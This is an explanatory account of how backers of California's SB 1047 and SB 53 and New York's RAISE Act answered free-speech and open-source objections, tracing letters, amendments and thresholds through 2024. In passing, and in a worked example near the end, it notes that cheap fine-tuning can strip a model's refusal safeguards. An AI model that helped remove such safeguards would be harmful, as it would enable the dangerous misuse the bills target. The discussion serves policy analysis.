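# How the sponsors of SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act answered free-speech and open-source objections

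## The three bills, the objections and the possible answers

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and New York took up three bills on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, and AI safety groups campaigned for them. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Its narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, became law at the end of that year, and the legislature rewrote it a few months later. All three concern rare and very large harms, such as mass deaths from a weapon built with a model's help.

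Critics said the bills would censor computer code, force companies to speak, or end the free publication of powerful models. The bills' backers answered differently at different times. The term "backers" avoids confusion, because the two states use "sponsor" differently. In California the legislator who carries a bill is its author and the outside groups formally behind it are its sponsors, while in New York the sponsor is the legislator.

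| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and legislators | California: Sen. Scott Wiener | California: Sen. Scott Wiener | New York: Sen. Andrew Gounardes, Assemblymember Alex Bores |
| Outside sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Economic Security California Action, Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Secure AI Project | No formal role for outside groups |
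| Passed | August 2024 | September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Core duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents | As passed: do not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As rewritten: duties close to those of SB 53 |
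| Fate | Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 | Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025; in force since January 2026 | Gov. Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and the rewritten version on March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The two California bills had slightly different sponsors. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit, among the sponsors of SB 1047. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee for the final vote, lists the Secure AI Project in the fund's place.

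The RAISE Act has two signatures because of a New York practice called the chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on the agreement that the legislature will amend it the next year. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the amendment replaced much of the act with text similar to California's law and kept several of the original provisions.

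### What the bills regulate

The bills apply to frontier models, which are the most capable models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the drafters used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. The usual threshold is 10^26 FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, over the course of training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that went to Newsom, also required that this computation cost more than $100 million. SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act have no cost requirement, and they reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

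Training produces a set of weights, a very large file of learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. Many leading companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the models. Others publish their weights, and a model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. People in the debate often call such models "open source", but open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it, while open-weight models usually come without their training data.

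Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. It usually costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. It can teach a model the vocabulary an insurance office uses, but can also undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

A safety duty on the original developer is much easier to meet while the weights stay on its servers. If users find a phrasing that gets instructions for a nerve agent out of the model, the developer can spot the requests in its logs, add a filter, close the accounts, retrain the model or withdraw it. None of this works on weights that are already public. The copies run on other people's machines, where the developer can't see how they are used, and someone with a modest budget can fine-tune the refusals away. The developer therefore has to make the model safe before release, including any versions that other people might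 later make from it.

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill's March 20 version, explains that a capability counted as hazardous even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. By August, the bill's shutdown duty covered only models and copies that the developer controlled. But the developer still had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include the removal of safeguards. The final bill called a model above its thresholds a "covered model" and extended many of the duties to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and certain altered versions.

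As passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined deployment to include making a model available to others for "modification" or "copying", which closely describes releasing its weights.

Supporters of SB 1047 concluded from the same facts that if nobody can recall a model, it should be checked before release. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argued that open models carry real risks of irreversible harm and that banning illegal use in the terms of service does not remedy them. The two sides disagree mostly about who should be responsible for what happens after release.

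### Four objections

Public statements against the bills tend to combine several objections. It helps to consider these separately, because an amendment that resolves one can make another worse.

One objection is that the bills restrain the publication of code. SB 1047 barred developers from making a covered model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and the RAISE Act as passed had a similar ban on deployment. To a free-speech lawyer this can look like a prior restraint, a government rule that stops speech before publication, which US courts almost always strike down. The argument depends on code being speech, an idea that comes from two lawsuits over encryption. In one of them, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program without first getting an export license. In *Bernstein v. Department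 of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so the best-known ruling that code is speech is not binding precedent.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. In that case, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming, and added that judges should consider what the code does when it runs. Neither case was about model weights, which no human wrote and nobody can read for their ideas, and lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning applies to them.

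A separate complaint is that the bills limit what models may output. The text of SB 1047 gives this complaint some basis. Its definition of critical harm included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model had provided "precise instructions", and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A developer's legal exposure therefore depended in part on the information in the model's answers.

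Much of the legal argument about these bills is about which level of scrutiny applies. Strict scrutiny is the usual test for laws that single out speech by its content. The state must show a compelling interest and a law drawn as narrowly as possible, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny, for laws aimed at something other than the message, requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the law. Deferential review requires little more than a sensible reason, and courts apply something close to it to some rules that make businesses disclose facts.

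The First Amendment also limits compelled speech, which is a legal duty to say or publish something. All three bills contain such duties. SB 1047 included many prohibitions, but it would also have required developers to publish redacted copies of their safety protocols and audit reports. Publication duties make up most of SB 53 and of the New York State Senate (2026) text that replaced the original RAISE Act. According to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*, an executive order of December 2025 called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws on First Amendment and other grounds.

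The last objection is that the bills make open release too risky in practice, whether or not they are constitutional. Under SB 1047, a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those fines could reach $10 million and then $30 million, not counting damages. Fines that large could deter a cautious company from releasing a model openly, even without a ban.

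According to Kohler's summary, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li worried that downstream developers would not build on a model that might one day stop working under the shutdown rule. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argued that the bill would also harm safety, because researchers who study how models work depend on open ones.

A change that answers one of these objections may leave another unanswered. Deleting the ban on risky releases answers the prior-restraint argument and greatly weakens the one about open models. But it leaves a statute made up largely of publishing duties, against which the compelled-speech argument is strongest. A narrower exemption for open models would help the people who release them, but it would not satisfy a critic who thinks the state should not judge model outputs at all.

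### Who objected

Civil-liberties groups raise the speech questions about these bills and know the precedents well. The best known are the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, and the American Civil Liberties Union. They don't sell AI models, and they worry about the power a law gives the government, whoever its first target is. In principle, better drafting can satisfy them.

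Open-source developers worry about whether they can keep publishing models and building on other people's. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research groups Answer.AI and fast.ai, opposed SB 1047, and so did the AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities that promotes open development. The Alliance called the bill's requirements technically infeasible, which is an objection to particular clauses that legislators can rewrite.

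The third camp consists of trade groups and investors. Fortune (2024) counted the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator among the critics of SB 1047. Some of their criticism was about the people behind the bill, so amendments could not answer it. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things", a reference to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI catastrophe.

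The camps overlap. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, lists Howard and the AI Alliance alongside the California Chamber of Commerce. Meta has published some of the best-known open-weight models and was also one of the large companies that SB 1047 would have regulated. It is therefore hard to tell whether Meta's open-source objections reflect its interest in open models or its interest in avoiding regulation, and winning over independent developers would not necessarily have changed the company's position.

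### Concession, rebuttal and recruitment

The backers could answer an objection by changing the bill (concession), by arguing that the objection was wrong in law or in fact (rebuttal), or by winning over critics or people the critics respected (recruitment).

A single clause can both concede something to critics and recruit them as supporters. The final SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with a seat for "a member of the open-source community", which would have changed developers' duties little but given some critics a role on the board. Concession and recruitment are also hard to separate in the case of Anthropic, an AI company that the bill would have covered, which proposed amendments and gave measured support after the legislature adopted some of them.

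Wiener described SB 1047 as a light-touch measure that codified commitments the largest companies had already made. This is a fair reply to a complaint about burden, but it does not answer the prior restraint objection, because a company's voluntary promise differs from a state command under the First Amendment.

Four kinds of evidence help show whether an answer worked, though they sometimes conflict. The most direct is whether a critic changed position. This is fairly easy to follow in California, where groups register their positions and the legislature's analyses print the lists. A group may also register as "support if amended", which means it will back the bill only if named changes are made. In September 2025, the list for SB 53 had eight opponents, all business associations. That is only mildly encouraging for the bill's backers, because a group missing from the list may have changed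 its position or may have been busy with something else.

Whether a bill passed and was signed is easier to verify, though harder to interpret. SB 1047 passed its last Senate vote 29 to 9, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In the passages of his veto message quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he criticized the bill for covering only large and expensive models and for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. Neither criticism concerns speech or open weights, so the veto is weak evidence that the bill's backers had answered those objections badly.

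Backers can always get a bill signed by giving up enough of it, so it matters which duties survived. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists full shutdown, safety measures before training and yearly outside audits among the parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. Backers lose little by dropping a clause nobody could have complied with. They lose more by giving up the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which for many of them was the point of the bill.

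The final test is whether the law holds up in court, which applies only to bills that were enacted. SB 1047 never became law, so no judge ruled on the legal arguments its defenders published in 2024. SB 53 and the RAISE Act can be tested in court, but if nobody challenges a statute, the fact that it remains in force doesn't show that a court would uphold it.

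## February to May 2024: SB 1047 and the first civil-liberties reply

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, about five months after publishing an outline for comment. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office's press release that day, described basic precautions for a handful of very large developers. The bill already included an advisory council to support open-source developers' work, but it did not exempt them. One of the supporters in the release was Eric Ries, who had founded Answer.AI with Jeremy Howard. Howard later opposed the bill.

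### What the spring text required

Most of the first version depended on a "positive safety determination". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, a developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, lists the capabilities that counted. A model had one if it made any of these much easier:

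- creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage
- damage of at least $500 million by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

The developer had to consider the question before training began. If it could make the determination, it certified this under penalty of perjury to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology, and the model was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Otherwise, the developer could still train the model, but first had to secure the weights against theft, build a way to shut the model down and write a safety protocol. It also had to follow industry best practice and guidance from the division and NIST, the federal standards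 agency.

The bill required the developer to test the model after training and reconsider the question. If the developer still could not make the determination, it had to put safeguards against misuse in place before release and set requirements for anyone who built derivative models. It could not start training or release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The order of these steps caused an early dispute. A coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that nobody can know what a model is capable of before training it, so a developer could never lawfully begin. The committee's analysts answered that a developer only had to determine whether it could make the safety determination, and that most developers probably could not at that stage. The analysts read the text correctly, but the day after the hearing, CalChamber (2024) still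 described the bill as requiring a positive safety determination before training. In June, a different committee's analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), quoted the same complaint approvingly, and that committee's amendments removed the provision.

The Senate analysts called the language "arguably overly vague", noted how many definitions and standards relied on the word "reasonable", and asked who would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models were covered. Wiener committed to working further on the definition and the standards. Some supporters wanted a stricter bill. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, asked for audits by the state or independent firms and for the removal of the $500 million floor on damage.

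The bill also imposed duties on cloud companies and anyone else operating a cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the bill's training threshold in under twelve days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, what the work was for, how the customer paid and which internet addresses it used. It also had to keep the records for seven years, give them to the division or the attorney general on request, and be able to shut everything down in an emergency.

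The bill also created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, praised that part.

### EFF's letter of March 26

A week before the hearing, the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote to the committee's chair with a position of "support if amended" (EFF 2024). It asked Wiener to refocus the bill on CalCompute, which would have meant dropping the safety rules.

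EFF's general complaint was that the bill tried to do too much and was unclear. It argued that if few people understood how to comply, only the richest companies could operate under the law. EFF also thought that focusing on long-term catastrophe drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

EFF then objected to particular phrases in the bill. The bill counted a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" as a safety incident, unless a user had requested the behavior. EFF pointed out that the bill defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior", and it questioned the exception for user requests. It also asked who would decide which other threats were of comparable severity, by what metric and with whose input. These are strong objections, since a developer with 72 hours to report an incident needs to know what counts as one. They are also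 the easiest kind for a legislator to satisfy, because better definitions would not weaken the bill.

The complaint about criminal penalties is weaker. EFF agreed that assessing risks is good and should be standard practice, but it objected to criminal penalties for developers who found that their safety determinations were wrong. It saw this as punishing people for failing to predict the future. But perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so an honest determination that turned out wrong would not have been a crime. Still, the bill made a company swear to a judgment about something very hard to measure, and a cautious executive might worry about how a prosecutor would interpret that judgment after a disaster. A grace period protected developers who reported a good-faith error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. EFF replied that problems might take longer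 than that to appear.

The letter also questioned whether a developer can make a model safe at all. EFF quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails. The malicious part of a phishing email is the web page or attachment it points to, which the model is never shown. The rest is an ordinary email, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. This is a problem for the bill's cyberattack clause, because an attack on a power grid may well begin with a phishing email. The argument applies less well to weapons, since few people have an innocent reason to want detailed instructions for making a nerve agent.

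EFF objected on privacy grounds to the customer records and to the unclear limits on when officials could demand them or require a shutdown. It warned of "troublesome government control" over models with legal uses. The objection is stronger for the records than for shutdowns, because the attorney general could seek a court order for a shutdown only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while cloud operators had to hand over records on request.

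EFF liked CalCompute but wanted the state to fund it fully, so that it would not depend on the companies it was supposed to compete with. The March text allowed private donations, and the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, raised the same concern. EFF also encouraged Wiener to include a way for people to keep commenting on the program, to guard against industry capture.

The letter contains no First Amendment argument. Although EFF had represented Bernstein, it did not call the ban on risky releases a prior restraint or claim that code or weights are speech. It also did not mention open-source developers, though it wrote that developers can't control what people do with models "once they are out in the world". EFF may have thought objections to the bill's drafting were more likely to persuade a committee, or it may not have settled its view on model weights. Either way, the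 group best placed to make the free-speech case in March 2024 had mostly asked for changes that the bill's backers could negotiate.

The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, called the bill "questionably constitutional" and warned that defending it in court would be expensive for California.

The legislature did not reduce the perjury risk that spring. The April text of the bill, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (California Legislature, 2024), renamed the safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and put developers' yearly certification of compliance under penalty of perjury.

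### Wiener's open letter of May 20

By May, people were arguing about the bill on social media. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) separated good-faith concerns from claims he considered inaccurate or inflammatory. He wrote mainly for developers and did not mention EFF.

He wrote emphatically that the bill did not ban training or deploying any model, require a license, threaten prison for training or deployment, or allow private lawsuits against developers. He also denied that it banned hazardous capabilities or that the legislature was rushing it through.

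He was right about licensing. Developers had to file certificates with the division but did not have to wait for its approval, and in some cases could file up to 30 days after release. Wiener added that he had personally rejected a licensing requirement, automatic liability for damage and a right for members of the public to sue. The lack of a licensing requirement also weakened the free-speech objection, because the rule that Bernstein challenged was a licensing scheme. Wiener did not make that connection, and his letter does not discuss free speech.

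Wiener's claim that the bill banned no deployment was too strong. The bill did forbid some releases, though it put no size or type of model off limits. Wiener acknowledged further down that the attorney general could stop a company from developing or releasing a model if it posed an imminent threat to public safety. Saying that the bill banned only unreasonably dangerous releases would have been more accurate and harder to contradict.

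The dispute over prison concerned the bill's perjury clause. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* reported that some critics claimed the Frontier Model Division could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. Wiener replied that perjury means intentionally lying to the government and that nobody is convicted of it for an honest mistake. The Chamber of Progress pointed out that developers did have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which can bring up to four years in prison in California. Both statements are correct. Wiener had the stronger legal argument, but his opponents could keep citing the word "perjury" as long as it stayed in the bill. Removing it would have weakened the bill only slightly, since its main enforcement tools were civil.

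On open source, Wiener answered that the bill "absolutely" did not ban it. Almost nobody who works with open weights trains models above the bill's threshold, so almost none of them would have had duties under it. The shutdown requirement also stopped applying once a model left the developer's possession. Critics had some excuse for missing this limit, because the law firm Benesch had told clients in February, in *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), that the bill would require a "kill switch". The California Senate Judiciary Committee had also described one that reached all copies and derivative models "on all computers and storage devices".

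Wiener offered much less to developers who did train such models and wanted to publish the weights. He wrote that they would have to test for hazardous capabilities and install reasonable safeguards if they found any. He did not explain what safeguard would survive fine-tuning by a stranger. Instead he wrote that current models did not have these capabilities and that the next generation probably would not either. That postponed the hardest case for anyone who wanted frontier models to stay open. If a future open model did turn out to be hazardous, the bill might well have made it impossible to release lawfully.

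Wiener also argued that the bill would clarify developers' legal position. California law already requires everyone to take reasonable care, and people can already sue the developer of a model that harms them. The bill would at least indicate what reasonable care involves. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's duties added to existing law rather than replacing it. A developer could have complied with the bill and still faced an ordinary negligence suit.

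In the letter, Wiener promised a town hall and wrote that he was considering changes to the definitions of "covered model" and "derivative model". The bill covered models above the computing threshold and any others that could be expected to perform about as well. An early draft set that performance level by the models of 2024, so as training methods improved, the bill would have covered cheaper and cheaper models, including some from startups and universities. Wiener had already agreed to delete the reference to 2024, which the committee's analysts described as a leftover from earlier amendments.

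The question about derivative models was how much fine-tuning should shift responsibility from the original developer to the person who altered the model. The trade groups complained that the March definition of covered models also included fine-tuning by customers. Wiener wrote that he wanted startups and academics who did not train frontier models from scratch to be certain they would have no new duties.

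Wiener did not answer several of EFF's points. He defended the customer checks as a way to keep malicious actors from getting powerful technology by deception, but did not discuss the privacy of the records or what officials could do with them. He described the bill as limited to "concrete and specific risks" without mentioning its open-ended clause on comparable threats. He presented CalCompute as one of the bill's benefits but did not respond to the proposal to limit the bill to CalCompute.

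### Whether EFF moved, and what it got

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 the day after Wiener's letter. The April analysis lists neither EFF nor ACLU California Action, the state lobbying arm of the American Civil Liberties Union, as a supporter or opponent. EFF probably wrote too late to be included, since its letter is dated the day the analysts last checked their web sources.

On June 18, after twelve weeks and several rounds of amendments, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed EFF as "support if amended", alongside Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance. ACLU California Action was again on neither side, but that is weak evidence of its views. Consumer Watchdog, for example, was also missing from the June list, even though it had published a favorable account of SB 1047 that spring.

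The number of registered opponents grew from nine in April to nineteen in June, plus two groups that opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Nearly all were trade and business associations.

EFF's requests had mixed results by the time the bill reached the governor. The Assembly committee made some of the changes in June. The Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* dates the removal of the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty to August.

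| EFF's objection or request in March | Final text |
|---|---|
| "Sustained sequence" and "unsafe behavior" have no definition | Both phrases gone; an incident must demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm |
| The clause on comparably severe threats is open-ended | Kept in substance, with slightly different wording |
| Criminal penalties for wrong safety determinations | Gone, along with the determinations themselves |
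| Cloud operators must keep customer records and hand them over on request | Kept, though only the attorney general could ask for them |
| Unclear government power over shutdowns | Developers' duty limited to models and copies they control; cloud operators' duty kept |
| A continuing way for people to give input, as a guard against industry capture | Partly met by a Board of Frontier Models with a seat for the open-source community, but also one for industry |
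| Refocus the bill on a fully funded CalCompute | Refused; CalCompute remained one part of a larger bill |

EFF deserves little credit for the change on perjury, because the same article attributes the August amendments to industry advice. The customer records were a missed opportunity, because privacy is a core concern for EFF and Oakland Privacy, and requiring officials to get a court order to see the records would have left the safety duties intact.

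The backers could not have accepted EFF's main request without giving up the purpose of SB 1047. After the veto, though, Wiener began SB 53 with a proposal much closer to that request, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025) still listed the public cluster first in that bill's subject line.

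## June to August 2024: the open-source amendments

In May, Wiener told open-source developers that he was considering changes. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reported that he announced three of them at a town hall soon afterwards. The bill would cover only models that cost at least $100 million to train. The shutdown duty would apply only to models in the developer's possession, and developers would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. All three changes went into the bill on June 5. The Assembly's privacy committee reworked them two weeks later, and in mid-August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved a final, larger set of changes.

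### The $100 million test

The bill that the Senate passed in May still had a performance test alongside its 10^26 FLOP threshold. The test covered any model likely to perform at least as well as one trained with that much computing power in 2024, so it would have reached cheaper models every year. The journalist Timothy Lee, who traced the bill's changes that July in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, reported that critics also feared officials would lower the computing threshold.

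The June 5 amendment deleted the performance test and added a cost threshold. A model was now covered only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOPs and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

The $100 million threshold made little difference at first, because 10^26 FLOPs cost about that much. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular AI newsletter and supported the bill, cited rough estimates from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of $70 million, or $110 million on rented chips of an older type. But computing gets cheaper, and if the cost of 10^26 FLOPs fell to $50 million, a developer could use twice that amount of computing before the bill applied. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing threshold, but only the legislature could lower the dollar threshold.

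The amendment almost completely resolved the complaint about startups and universities, since very few of them could spend $100 million on computing for one model. It did much less for Meta. Llama 3.1, the most powerful open-weight model when Meta released it in July, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train, less than half the limit, but Lee thought Meta's next generation could easily exceed the threshold.

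### The shutdown duty

In the May text, a full shutdown meant stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer "within the custody, control, or possession of a person". A worried reader could take "a person" to mean anyone who had downloaded the weights. The June 5 amendment replaced "a person" with the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. It also added an exception for models under a license "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. Few developers would have recognized this as a description of an open license, which anyone can accept on the same terms.

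The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection simplified them. The new definition applied the duty to a derivative only if it was "controlled by a developer". The committee's analysts wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The committee's draft still referred to "a covered model" without saying who controlled it, and the August amendments added the same limit for covered models.

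This fully answered the kill-switch complaint but somewhat weakened the bill's safety protections. As Mowshowitz pointed out, the bill excused developers of open models from a duty they could not perform. The June amendments likewise excused them from reporting other people's misuse of copies they did not control.

One shutdown requirement still affected some users of open models. The operator of a very large computing cluster had to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, whatever model the customer was running. Few people who download models need that much computing power.

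### Fine-tuning thresholds

The May text defined every copy of a model, modified or not, as a derivative. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition. A lab that published its weights could therefore have been responsible for a model another company built on them, even if that company spent more on training than the lab had. Mowshowitz considered this the bill's biggest flaw.

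On June 5 the legislature adopted a fix close to one he had suggested. A fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOPs, the threshold was 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs. Outsiders might not know how much computing the original training had taken, so the original developer had to give them enough information to calculate the threshold. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described derivative models as one of the bill's sticking points.

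The privacy committee then replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOPs. Anyone who used at least that much computing power to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties.

The committee's analysts doubted that this would work. Below the threshold, the original developer remained responsible for what other people did to its model, and very little fine-tuning is needed to change a model. According to leaked figures that the analysts thought roughly right, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI told customers that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the analysts put at about 200,000 tokens. The original training used about 65 million times as much text. The analysts wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a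 model's safety across such a range. They proposed letting the state adjust the threshold from 2027, when more evidence would be available.

In August the legislature added a second condition, that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, noted in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change the $10 million figure. Developers would also count only their own fine-tuning. This mattered for open models, which several others may have fine-tuned before a developer downloads them.

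At Clark's prices, 3 × 10^25 FLOPs cost between $21 million and $33 million, so in 2024 the $10 million condition exempted no one beyond those already below the computing threshold. But it would keep small companies exempt if computing became much cheaper or officials lowered that threshold.

Two of the committee's other amendments left open developers worse off. One abolished the limited duty exemption, which a developer could claim by showing that its model was no more capable than one already known to be safe. A company whose open models were less capable than the leading closed ones might have relied on it.

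The committee also rewrote the clause on dangerous releases. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The analysts thought this might require only that developers try their best, so they wrote a plain prohibition. This clarified the duty but also gave critics a clearer example of a prior restraint.

### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

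On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Appropriations Committee that its position was "support if amended". It wanted the state to deter catastrophes instead of prescribing how to prevent them. Under its plan, each large developer would write and publish a safety protocol, and the state would not decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, officials could act only if a company failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a poor protocol would count against the company in court.

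The legislature adopted part of this plan. Its most important change for developers was to the standard they had to meet. The spring text required them to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The June text required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, which did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The August text required "reasonable care", which judges know how to apply because it is the usual standard in negligence cases. It concerns the developer's conduct, whereas an assurance about how a model will behave may prove false however carefully the developer worked.

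The California Legislature's final text listed four factors for a court to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other developers could have hurt a company that published its weights, since competitors with closed models can promise to monitor users and withdraw a dangerous model.

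The legislature also narrowed the bill's coverage from harms that a model "caused or enabled" to those it "caused or materially enabled" in the August text. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer has not materially enabled the harm. The rule is sensible, but it offers little protection to the developer of a $100 million model, because hardly any criminals could build one from scratch.

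A related amendment made the bill stricter. In June the legislature had excluded harms from "publicly accessible" information, and in August it narrowed that exclusion to information an ordinary person could reasonably find. Calvin wrote that the bill would therefore still cover harm from a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon.

The amendments removed the perjury clause, as Anthropic had asked. Developers would instead send the attorney general a statement of compliance, and existing law on false documents would apply to it. Developers could be fined only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could still seek an injunction earlier.

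The amendments also eliminated the Frontier Model Division but moved much of its work to the existing Government Operations Agency. Under a board that grew from five members to nine, the agency would update the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors. The rules for auditors, which had been guidance, became binding. Anthropic had wanted the agency's role limited to raising the threshold.

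Abolishing the division reduced the bureaucracy, but it also affected the speech question by adding to what the state would compel companies to publish. Developers would previously have filed their safety protocols and audit reports with the division. Without it, they would have to publish redacted copies. Anthropic had asked for publication of the protocols.

Wiener said that the August amendments addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry, and that they built on earlier changes for "the unique needs of the open source community" (quoted in Zeff, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, 2024). The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) similarly described the August amendments as an attempt to make the bill more palatable to Silicon Valley.

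The dates support Wiener's account, since the cost test, the limit on shutdowns and the first fine-tuning threshold all came before Anthropic's letter. The $10 million threshold is harder to attribute. Calvin listed it as a change for open source, but the number matches Anthropic's proposal, which set the threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Both Anthropic and open-source groups wanted "reasonable assurance" changed.

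Anthropic did not get every change it had asked for. The amended bill still required cloud companies to collect information about large customers, and it still gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, where Anthropic had wanted 15 days. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain.

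Anthropic had changed its position after concessions that it had listed in advance, which is good evidence that the concessions persuaded the company. But neither of its letters mentions open-weight models, so the change is poor evidence that the concessions solved the open-source problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab spends $110 million training a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOPs, then publishes the weights. A startup spends $2 million on computing to fine-tune the model so that it stops refusing requests. Another firm spends $12 million adapting the model to a new purpose. At the lab's price per FLOP, the startup uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOPs and the other firm about 1.1 × 10^25.

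| | May text | August text, at 2024 prices | August text, if computing later costs a third as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup, $2 million | Almost no duties to the state | No duties under the bill | No duties under the bill |
| Other firm, $12 million | Almost no duties to the state | No duties: too little computing | All the duties of a developer, for its own version |
| Lab | Responsible for its own model and both altered versions | Must take reasonable care over its own model and both altered versions | Must take reasonable care over its own model and the startup's version |

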